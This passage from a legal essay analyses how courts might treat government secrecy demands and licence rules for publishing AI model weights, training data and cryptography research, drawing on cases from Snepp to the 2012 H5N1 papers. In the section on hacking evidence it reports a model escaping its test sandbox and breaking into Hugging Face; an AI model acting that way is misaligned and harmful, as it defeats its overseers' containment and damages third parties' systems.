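On this reasoning, a developer may publish the results of its own tests on its model, but may have to keep secret what a government tester told it. That would help a developer challenging the findings rule, as long as it had kept the two kinds of results separate.

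### Sealing a private invention

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 goes further than these gag orders, because it covers information that the speaker created alone. The Patent Office shows applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency thinks publishing an invention might harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation if they obey. Several thousand orders are in force, most of them on inventions the government paid for.

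Inventors who went to court have mostly sought money, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether the Act violates the First Amendment. The government's best defence is that applying for a patent is voluntary, so an inventor who asks for a monopoly accepts the review that comes with it. This consent is much weaker than Snepp's, because the inventor receives no secrets from the government and the secrecy order also covers papers and lectures that have nothing to do with the patent. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an application by three Israeli scientists for a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. They had already described it at conferences, and officials withdrew the order within days.

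The Act would be a poor substitute for the data rule because it covers only developers who file for patents. AI developers can instead keep their training methods as trade secrets or publish them.

### How AI developers acquire ties

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a Commerce Department testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to their new models before and after release. Anthropic has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to find out whether its models reveal weapons information.

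Depending on its terms, such an agreement might leave the developer free to publish its own results, or it might let officials review them first. Under *Snepp*, a court would probably enforce a review clause that the developer had accepted freely. Even without a review clause, the Twitter ruling suggests that a court would enforce secrecy about classified results that officials had shared.

A security clearance brings stricter obligations. The presidential order on classified information requires everyone to sign a nondisclosure agreement before getting access. People cleared for the most sensitive intelligence, which includes much of the NSA's work, also make a lifelong promise to submit writing on related subjects for review. An AI researcher who made that promise would be in nearly the same position as Snepp.

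A secrecy agreement binds the person who signs it, so a company with 20 cleared engineers and 2,000 uncleared ones can still publish what the uncleared engineers find. But officials may object that a paper draws on what a cleared colleague learned, and the company would struggle to disprove this without knowing the secret. A careful company would keep its cleared staff away from work it meant to publish, which is difficult if they are also its best experts in the field.

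The President's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a looser arrangement between developers and the government. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, developers may show the government certain advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days focused on hacking ability and other security concerns. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. In November the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what developers have agreed to.

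The firm doubts that the scheme is really voluntary. Although Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5 and worked with officials to reduce the risks, the Commerce Department imposed export controls ten days after the executive order. Officials also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

### The cryptographers, 1977 to 1981

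The NSA had a similar problem in the late 1970s, when academics began to develop strong ciphers openly. In 1977 an agency employee warned an engineering society about the arms export rules, and the warning frightened some of the society's members. Ronald Rivest and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had offered to mail readers of *Scientific American* a paper on their new cipher, RSA, but they held the copies back for several months while lawyers considered the matter. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented papers at a conference that October in place of two graduate students, on a university lawyer's advice.

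In the spring of 1978 the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose secrecy orders on inventors outside government. One order went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on a cipher device. Another went to Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had designed a voice scrambler for radios. Davida and Nicolai's group complained publicly. Officials withdrew Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's by the autumn.

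The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted Congress to give the agency some control over publishing on cryptography. He also agreed to talks through the American Council on Education, an association of universities. In February 1981 the council's study group recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage research. By most accounts the NSA objected to only a few of the papers it received.

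This arrangement raised few First Amendment problems because authors who refused lost nothing. It also depended on authors owning their work and being able to publish it in a journal the next month if they disagreed with the agency.

### The cryptography pause of 2026

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the recent dispute to the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

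Accounts differ on whether every company complied. VandeHei writes that this is unclear, but Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that all three did, Anthropic in October and the others in November. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays that the agency wanted a small team working closely with it to do any further research. At that point neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request.

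On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said they had added safeguards to stop people from using their models to find such flaws.

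A day later, Wheatley recounts, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering firmer controls. Researchers at private companies would need security clearances to continue this work, and the agency would get the first look at any code-breaking discovery. It had not decided how broadly to apply the controls or how to enforce them. Security experts thought the plan was unworkable because many of the researchers are foreigners who could lose access to their own work. One of the experts, Christopher Soghoian, said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

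The older cases leave open whether the government can use a clearance requirement to impose an insider's obligations on someone with no ties to it. Snepp made his promise in return for a job and access to secrets, but a mathematician at an AI company would get only permission to continue work she was already free to do. The Second Circuit's answer to the FBI fits her case well, since the government alone would have created her tie to it. *Butterworth* also fits, because she would have found the weakness herself. A court that followed those rulings would probably treat the requirement as a licence to do research and publish it, and test it like any other prior restraint.

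The government would reply that the harm is serious. A flaw in a widely used cipher could expose banks and military networks at once, and officials might show a judge in private that foreign services were looking for the same flaw. If they could name the cipher and the systems that depended on it, they would have a better claim to "direct" and "immediate" harm than they had against Morland's article. This argument supports delaying publication while people replace the cipher, but it does not obviously support an indefinite rule for every mathematician in the field. No statute makes discoveries about codes secret from birth, as the Atomic Energy Act does for weapons design.

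The first-look proposal is easier to defend. If companies had to notify the NSA and wait a short fixed period, and the NSA had to ask a court for a longer delay, the proposal would resemble the timetable the Second Circuit suggested. Without a deadline, it would have the same defect as the findings rule.

### When a request is a threat

The pause that the NSA asked for in 2026 was only a request, and officials may ask. A developer who wanted to challenge it would have to show that the request was really a threat, and the leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo was New York's financial regulator. The association alleged that she had told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote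 that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech for them. Judges look at the whole context, and in particular at

- the official's words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

The NSA does not license AI models, but a company that receives a request from it presumably knows that the government can shut down its models. The June order showed how quickly the Commerce Department could do so, and in July the head of the department's export bureau reminded companies of that power. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

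Other facts suggest cooperation. The companies took their findings to the government themselves, and VandeHei says all three were glad that the agency then warned the public. Wheatley relays that the pause extremely frustrated Anthropic's researchers, but a request can frustrate people without making them feel threatened. On the facts now public, a judge would probably call this persuasion. An email that linked the pause to export controls, or to approval of a model awaiting release, could change that conclusion.

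*Vullo* also protects speech, whereas a pause mainly stops research, and courts have said little about whether the First Amendment protects running an experiment. A request to withhold results a company already has is much easier to describe as a limit on speech.

The justices stressed in 1980 that Snepp did not claim duress, but an AI company might be able to. Anthropic accepted conditions on future releases while the Commerce Department was deciding whether to lift the June order. If officials later enforced a secrecy or review clause that a company had signed in such circumstances, the company could argue that it had never freely agreed.

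### Who could sue

A company that receives a request often has good reasons not to sue. HSF Kramer advises that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation, citing Anthropic's experience in June. The agency is also a valuable customer. Defense One (2026) reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute.

The National Rifle Association could sue because Vullo had pressed other companies to drop it, and it was harmed as a result. When officials press a developer about its own research, the developer that could complain is also the one that gave in, so somebody else would have to bring the case.

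Readers who sue over withheld research are unlikely to succeed. The Supreme Court recognises a right to receive information, but only from a willing speaker, and a company that has agreed to stay silent is not one. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court held that they had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause future removals. A university cryptographer who sued over Anthropic's unpublished results would have even more trouble, because she would need to prove that the company would have published them if the NSA had not asked it to wait, and only the company and the agency have the evidence.

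An employee who made the discovery has a closer interest, but the company normally controls what its staff publish, and the First Amendment does not stop a private employer from refusing permission. The employee would also have to show that the government caused the refusal, and would risk their job by trying. Davida and Nicolai, by contrast, received the 1978 secrecy orders in their own names and could complain about them to the press.

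A formal rule would make a lawsuit much easier. If a clearance requirement removed a foreign mathematician from her own project, she could point to the rule as the cause of her loss, and so could a small laboratory that had never agreed to anything. Officials who want to avoid a court ruling therefore have a reason to keep making informal requests. Even someone who proved coercion might not recover damages for the lost time. After the Supreme Court revived the National Rifle Association's case, the Second Circuit ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

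## How a licence rule for model weights would fare

A federal licence requirement for posting the weights of the most capable models would give developers a clear rule to challenge in court. If Congress wrote the requirement and judges decided that weights are not speech, it would very probably survive. If judges decided that weights are speech, the outcome would depend mainly on how long officials could delay a release and whether people could already download an equally capable foreign model.

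### What officials have tried and proposed

NTIA's 2024 report weighed limits on open weights against two alternatives, monitoring the models or leaving them alone, and recommended monitoring. Limits might keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons, and might stop rival countries from building on American work. But researchers need weights to study safety and bias, talent might move abroad, and the danger would remain if other countries did not adopt similar limits. The report also described people making sexual abuse images of children with models that a size threshold would miss, because they are far smaller than the 10 billion parameters at which its definition of a "dual-use" model began.

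Six months later, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* that the rule did not control open-weight models. It also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, according to ArentFox Schiff's guide *The Parting Blow*, so each bigger open release would have raised the threshold and freed more closed models from control. When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

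Critics thought the exemption for published models defeated the rule's purpose. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that anyone could already download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In court, the exemption would help the government by showing that Commerce regards weights as something export law can control, but it would also help challengers by showing that the department once chose to leave published weights unrestricted. An agency may change its policy, but it has to explain why.

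The Trump administration considered limits on open-weight models in July 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, according to Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign but said it opposed a ban. In August the administration finished its voluntary testing framework but did not publish it. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

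Congress has gone further than the agencies. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. By early December there were three more developed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

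- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Rep. Sara Jacobs and her co-sponsors had published an outline of it two weeks earlier.
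- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block dangerous models.

None of the three is law. The MONITOR Act is closest to the weight rule, but its licence would also cover companies that sell access to a model without releasing its weights.

### Authority: a statute or a letter

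Suppose Commerce, without a new statute, sent one developer an is-informed letter stating that posting its weights now needed an export licence. The developer would repeat the objections that lawyers raised to the June order and add that the published exclusion covers anything posted for everyone. Even Rep. Lieu, who co-sponsored a bill to require an off switch for advanced models, wrote in July that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The letter's best protection would be that export controls are exempt from ordinary judicial review.

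A statute is safer because it would end most of the argument over the President's authority. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the 1952 steel seizure case that this authority is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. A general law would also be much harder to attack as retaliation against one company. And if Congress writes findings, judges can defer to them, as in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

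Government findings don't settle everything, however. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Supreme Court overturned a newspaper's conviction for reporting on a confidential inquiry into a judge. Virginia's legislature had declared such reports a clear and present danger to justice, but the Court said judges must examine such claims for themselves when speech is at stake. A finding that open weights "may pose risks" would therefore not help the government much. Its lawyers would want one that specifies the harm and the kind of model that causes it, and explains why publishing the weights makes it worse.

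If the operative section of a law required approval before a developer "deploys" a model but did not mention posting files, an open-weight developer would argue that Congress meant to cover only commercial services. A sentence expressly covering the publication of weights would prevent the dispute.

The Administrative Procedure Act would also apply again under a new statute, unless Congress exempted the licensing scheme. The agency would have to publish a draft rule, respond to comments, and explain its reasons for the threshold. Mark and Scher therefore expect limits on agency rulemaking, rather than the First Amendment, to be the main obstacle to requiring approval before models are released.

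### If weights are not speech

The government would probably win on whether the First Amendment covers an ordinary commercial release, at least in the Third Circuit, where the challenger must show that a law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues for the same result for weights in general, on the grounds that a ban on transmitting dangerous weights targets what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code, which is far more expressive.

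The constitutional test would then be very lenient. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, the Supreme Court wrote that a legislature may act on "rational speculation" without evidence. Congress would not have to prove that an open model had ever hurt anyone. It also would not matter that similar Chinese models exist, because a law can be rational without being effective.

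The developer's remaining arguments would concern procedure. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court faulted a safety agency for dropping a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags without considering whether to require airbags alone. Similarly, an agency that refused to consider staged release, or set a threshold far below the level of models that anyone could already download, might have to redo the rulemaking. That would delay the rule by a year or two, but the agency could adopt it again with better reasons.

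Even in this scenario, refusing to license a whole release, including its paper and source code, would give the developer a First Amendment case that officials could have avoided.

### If weights are speech

If a university that shares weights saved at intervals during training persuaded a judge that the First Amendment applies, the next dispute would be over the level of scrutiny. Courts would probably treat a threshold based on the number of computing operations as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did to the TikTok law.

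A capability threshold is less certain, but a recent precedent helps the government. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a city treated billboards differently from signs on the business they advertised. An official had to read a sign to know which rule applied, and the Supreme Court held that this alone does not make a law content-based. A regulator who measures whether a model can break into a test network has a stronger claim to neutrality than the city did, since nobody has to read the model's prose. Tests of the instructions a model gives for making weapons would remain hard to defend.

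Officials could also undermine the rule's content neutrality by what they say about their motives. A law firm or lobbyist seeking a ban on Chinese models might complain about Chinese propaganda in their answers, which is a complaint about content. Others treat the problem as a trade issue. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP", and replies that dumping and theft have their own legal remedies. A judge who saw mostly commercial complaints in the record might doubt that security was the real reason for the rule.

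A general licence of the MONITOR type has an advantage over a rule that singles out publication, because it covers every way of releasing a dangerous model. That makes it more like the ordinary nuisance law in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). The Supreme Court let New York use that law to close a bookshop where customers were engaging in prostitution, and saw no First Amendment problem. The comparison is limited, because New York did not object to the sale of books, whereas the licence would forbid posting the weights.

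### The licence itself

Once weights count as speech, the licence is a prior restraint, and the procedures it needs depend on the level of scrutiny. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) set the range. In *Freedman*, a cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, must approve the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and must get a prompt ruling from a judge. *Thomas* involved permits for large gatherings in a park, which did not depend on what people would say there. For such a system the Court required only clear standards and a chance to go to court.

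If the licensing threshold is neutral, the government would cite the park case. A careful drafter would follow *Freedman* anyway, because the burden is small and it is uncertain how a court would classify the rule. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, likewise recommends that Congress build First Amendment protections into any licence, because it is unclear whether weights are speech. A deadline is probably the most valuable of these protections, because a regulator that can test a model indefinitely has something close to a ban, while one that must approve the model or sue within 30 days is imposing a delay.

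A licence rule's standards matter as much as its deadlines. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as letting the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and a test that loose would let an official refuse almost anything. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, was more exact. Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds included help with making or releasing a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A judge could review a refusal against that definition.

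If officials used the administration's present framework to refuse permission to publish, it would fail even the lenient version of this test, because a developer can't show that it meets a standard it hasn't seen. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers.

The SAFE AI Act has a similar problem in its first 18 months, because the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, while most other measures would not yet be in place. The Secretary could therefore stop a publication before anyone had written the safety standards that would justify stopping it. Courts might accept this for a real emergency lasting a few weeks, but not as the ordinary way of licensing models.

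### The evidence on biology

How much proof the government needs also depends on the level of scrutiny. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), after California tried to stop shops from selling violent video games to children. The state had psychological studies that found small correlations with aggression, but the Court wanted evidence that the games caused it and said that the state bore the risk of uncertainty. Under intermediate scrutiny, judges accept reasonable predictions based on substantial evidence, as they did with TikTok.

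*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence on weapons-related biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks together resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain that too.

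A developer would use this trial to argue that the danger is conjecture, and the argument would be strong under the video game ruling. In the trial, models available in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It did not cover people with laboratory training, who are more likely to make weapons, or models retrained on virology data, which open weights permit. The models tested are also more than a year old. A judge applying the deferential approach of the TikTok ruling could read the same result as a warning about the next generation of models, especially if Congress had said so.

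### The evidence on hacking

The government has stronger evidence on hacking. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That supports the claim that a leading model can do serious damage. But Anthropic never published Mythos's weights, so the review is not direct evidence about open release, and faster patching can partly solve the problem of attackers exploiting known flaws.

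In July, according to Lieu's office, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped the sandbox in which the company was testing it and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A Lawfare article reports that the attack involved a combination of OpenAI models, one of them a stronger model that the company had not released. The attack is much better evidence of the danger than a benchmark, because the target was a real company's system.

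The breach is weak evidence for the weight rule, though, because the models were closed, the accident happened during the developer's own testing, and a licence for posting weights would not have prevented it. Opponents of limits already make similar arguments. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) points out that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. The breach therefore supports a general licence better than one aimed at publication.

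To connect these findings to open models, the government would need to show what an attacker gains from having the weights. It could remove an open model's safeguards and compare its performance on realistic attacks with that of closed models an attacker could trick through a website. If the open model did much more damage, officials would have direct evidence of the added risk. If the two did about as well, the rule would seem to burden one group of developers for a danger that all of them create.

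### Foreign models and copies already downloaded

Under any heightened test, the government must also show that the rule would work. In the 1994 cable television case that the justices later cited in ruling against TikTok, the Supreme Court required a law to relieve the stated harm "in a direct and material way", and sent the case back for more evidence on that point. A developer would argue that American limits are futile, and could cite Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese startup Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. According to Truth on the Market, it rated near the best public models of early 2026.

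According to Lawfare, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by only four to seven months, depending on the measure. Since the leading American companies mostly keep their best weights private, the rule would make a difference only when an American developer wanted to publish a model stronger than the best open one available. Blocking that release would keep the model's abilities from the public for perhaps half a year, until a foreign laboratory caught up.

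Half a year may help people repairing software a good deal. Just Security concedes that export controls can gain time and make a rival's progress harder, but doubts they can determine who leads. The government could also repeat its argument from the TikTok case that it may address a problem in stages, but Congress has no later stage available here because it cannot make a Chinese laboratory apply for an American licence.

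The rule could reach American websites that host foreign weights, which would make Kimi K3 harder to find but not unavailable. It would also raise the question of readers' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it delivered communist propaganda from abroad. If weights are speech, an American researcher who wants Kimi K3 could cite that ruling against the rule.

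A licence rule cannot recall copies already downloaded, so forbidding people to repost an old model would punish publication without restoring secrecy. Limiting the rule to future models would avoid this problem. The drafter could also borrow the Diffusion Rule's moving threshold and require a licence only for models more capable than the best one already published anywhere. The rule would then never prevent Americans from posting a model already published abroad.

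A licence rule that measured capability by computing operations would stop some harmless releases and miss some dangerous ones, because a cheaply trained model can outperform an expensive one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for about $5.6 million in computing costs, and that the model came close to GPT-4-class performance on several tests. A rule based on tests of ability would fit the danger better, but a court would be more likely to call it content-based.

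### Delay and staged access

The developer would next argue that a milder measure would be enough. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), about a radio station that broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, the Supreme Court observed that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it. Congress could instead raise the penalties for AI-assisted hacking, but this would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service, which American prosecutors rarely reach.

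Staged access is a more serious alternative. Anthony Barrett, in a comment that NTIA quotes, proposed that a developer first offer a model through a controlled service and post the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. Researchers could get early copies under contract. This would preserve most of the delay that a ban provides while leaving the developer free to publish eventually.

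Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government can lose if it has not tried milder measures. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept protesters 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, because the state had not shown that narrower measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors, would fail. Officials who could describe what went wrong during a year of staged releases would be in a far better position than those who started with a ban.

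Even a short delay in publishing a model's weights would have costs. Security researchers could not inspect the model when attackers were most interested in its closed version, and small companies would pay more for AI in the meantime. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has been telling lawmakers about these costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Courts do not give much weight to economic costs alone, but the loss to research is a burden on speech and would count.

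### What a winning developer would get

A developer who wins a First Amendment challenge may not get the whole rule struck down. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a challenger to a whole law under the First Amendment must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The weight rule would cover commercial releases, research releases and perhaps models that act as hacking tools, so a judge would more likely exempt the university's checkpoints than strike down the whole rule.

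The order might also protect only the people who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges probably cannot issue injunctions protecting people who are not parties to the case. It left open whether judges may still set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, which gives challengers another reason to prefer a statute under which that act still applies.

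Delay would favour the government, as it did in the gun-file case. A statutory deadline would limit the delay and give a cautious judge less reason to intervene early.

### Which versions would survive

Congress has the best chance in court with a law that expressly covers publishing weights, applies only to models stronger than any already available, and lets officials delay a release for a fixed period of a few months while defenders prepare. The law would require officials to measure hacking ability or something equally concrete, publish their standards, give vetted researchers early access, and go to court for any longer delay. I expect it would survive, even if weights are speech and foreign models keep improving.

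A permanent licensing requirement set by statute, with clear standards but no deadline for decisions, would be upheld if weights are not speech. If they are speech, it would probably fail for research releases and might survive for commercial ones, depending on what the evidence on hacking showed about open models in particular. The same requirement, if limited to models that help with biological weapons, would face a harder test because regulators would be judging the information a model gives, and the Hong trial would be very strong evidence for challengers.

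A rule that set its threshold only by computing operations, applied to models weaker than Kimi K3, and covered reposting would fail as futile if weights are speech. If they are not, the agency would still have to explain the threshold. The least defensible version is an open-ended letter from the Commerce Department that forbids one named developer to post its weights, cites a classified test, and sets no standard for lifting the ban. No statute clearly supports such a letter, and if weights are speech, it is the kind of order that the Pentagon Papers ruling presumes unconstitutional. A developer might still spend months complying with it before a judge ruled against it.

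## How limits on publishing training data and methods would fare

The data rule, a licence requirement for publishing listed datasets or training methods, would probably fail in court even if the weight rule survived. The argument that weights are only a tool hardly applies to methods papers, which researchers write to tell other people what they tried, what worked, and why they think it did.

Datasets are a closer question. Much of the text that developers use to train language models comes from books, articles and websites, which are speech no matter who collects them. A scientific dataset is mostly a list of facts. One row might record that a particular mutation helps a virus bind to human cells. A biologist can learn something by reading that row, which isn't true of a single model weight.

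The government could answer that people feed a dataset with ten million rows to a training program instead of reading it. Judge Krause's test in the gun-file case depends on whether the recipient is a person or a machine. The argument is fair for some files, such as text already converted into numbers for one particular model. It is weak for the datasets officials would most want to restrict. A table of mutations worries them because it identifies the mutations that matter, so they are objecting to the information in it.

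### Prescription records and the remark about information

The main precedent on whether data is speech is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), about a Vermont law on prescription records. Pharmacies sold data companies records of what each doctor had prescribed. The companies sold their analyses to drug makers, whose sales representatives used them to persuade individual doctors to prescribe brand-name drugs. Vermont restricted the sale of the records, and their use in marketing, unless the doctor consented. Vermont hoped that weaker sales pitches would lead doctors to prescribe cheaper generic drugs.

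Appeals courts had disagreed about laws like Vermont's. Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* recounts that the First Circuit upheld New Hampshire's version because it saw the data as a commodity, like beef jerky. The Second Circuit found Vermont's law unconstitutional because it thought the First Amendment protects even "dry information", and six Supreme Court justices agreed that the law was unconstitutional. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech".

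Anyone challenging the data rule would quote that sentence, but the Court did not decide whether the records themselves were speech. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) noted that the Court spoke only of a "strong argument" that they were. Kennedy did not have to decide, because the law also stopped drug makers from using the records when they talked to doctors, while researchers and the state's own campaign for generics could use them freely. He thought the law would fail even if the records were a mere commodity, so Krause was free to set the sentence aside. Most trial judges would probably still follow it, since the Court had already said much the same in *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, the case about the illegally recorded phone call.

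Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent would not help the government much either. He considered the law an ordinary commercial regulation and feared "a Pandora's Box" of challenges to similar regulations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. But he stressed that pharmacies had gathered the records because regulations required them to, whereas AI developers and university laboratories mostly gather their data for their own reasons.

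*Sorrell* is weaker support for the claim that a restriction would then fail. Vermont disliked how persuasive the sales visits were, and Kennedy replied that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". Officials defending the data rule would have a much better reason, the fear that somebody might build a weapon. But exemptions could weaken their case. Vermont claimed to be protecting doctors' privacy while it let almost everyone except marketers have the records, and the justices did not believe that the law served that purpose. A judge would likewise doubt that a dataset was dangerous if thousands of academics could freely download it.

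### The bird flu papers

The closest real example of the data rule comes from virology. The H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had similar results. Both had American government funding. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

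American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on the misuse of biology, to review the papers. The board had no legal authority over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it recommended that the journals remove details that "could enable the direct misuse of the research" before publishing. Authorised researchers would still have received the full methods, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. In March 2012, after the authors had revised the papers and provided further explanation, the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared within about three months.

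If the board had been a licensing agency and a judge had reviewed its refusal in January 2012, an expert panel would have told the judge that publication was dangerous, then withdrawn that advice two months later. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, though it also shows that a short delay can be useful, because the board learned something in the meantime. The board's December wording, "could enable," would not have met the Pentagon Papers test because it falls far short of showing that harm will surely follow. The same gap weakened the hydrogen bomb ruling.

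The plan to share the full methods privately also had a legal problem, because American export law's exclusion for published information covers only what a scientist releases openly. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article about a later experiment with horsepox, points out that export controls would have kept the withheld H5N1 details from the foreign health agencies that track flu.

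### Fouchier's export licence

The Dutch government told Fouchier that submitting his paper to an American journal was an export that required a licence. It relied on a 2009 European Union regulation that controls the export of listed pathogens and of technical data about them, with exceptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. Fouchier first said publicly that he would not apply, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported. He could have faced up to six years in prison, so he applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April 2012. His employer then sued to establish that he had never needed it.

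In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government, as CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports. The court found that making the virus spread through the air was "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research. It also said that courts should read exceptions to the rules strictly to preserve the rules, and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

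In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because the medical center already had its licence and so had nothing left to sue over, which meant the lower court should not have taken the case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher who followed the dispute, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that the appeals court never decided whether the work was basic research or whether officials could demand a licence. He said most people thought the requirement still stood, and that a scientist who objects should go to court before applying.

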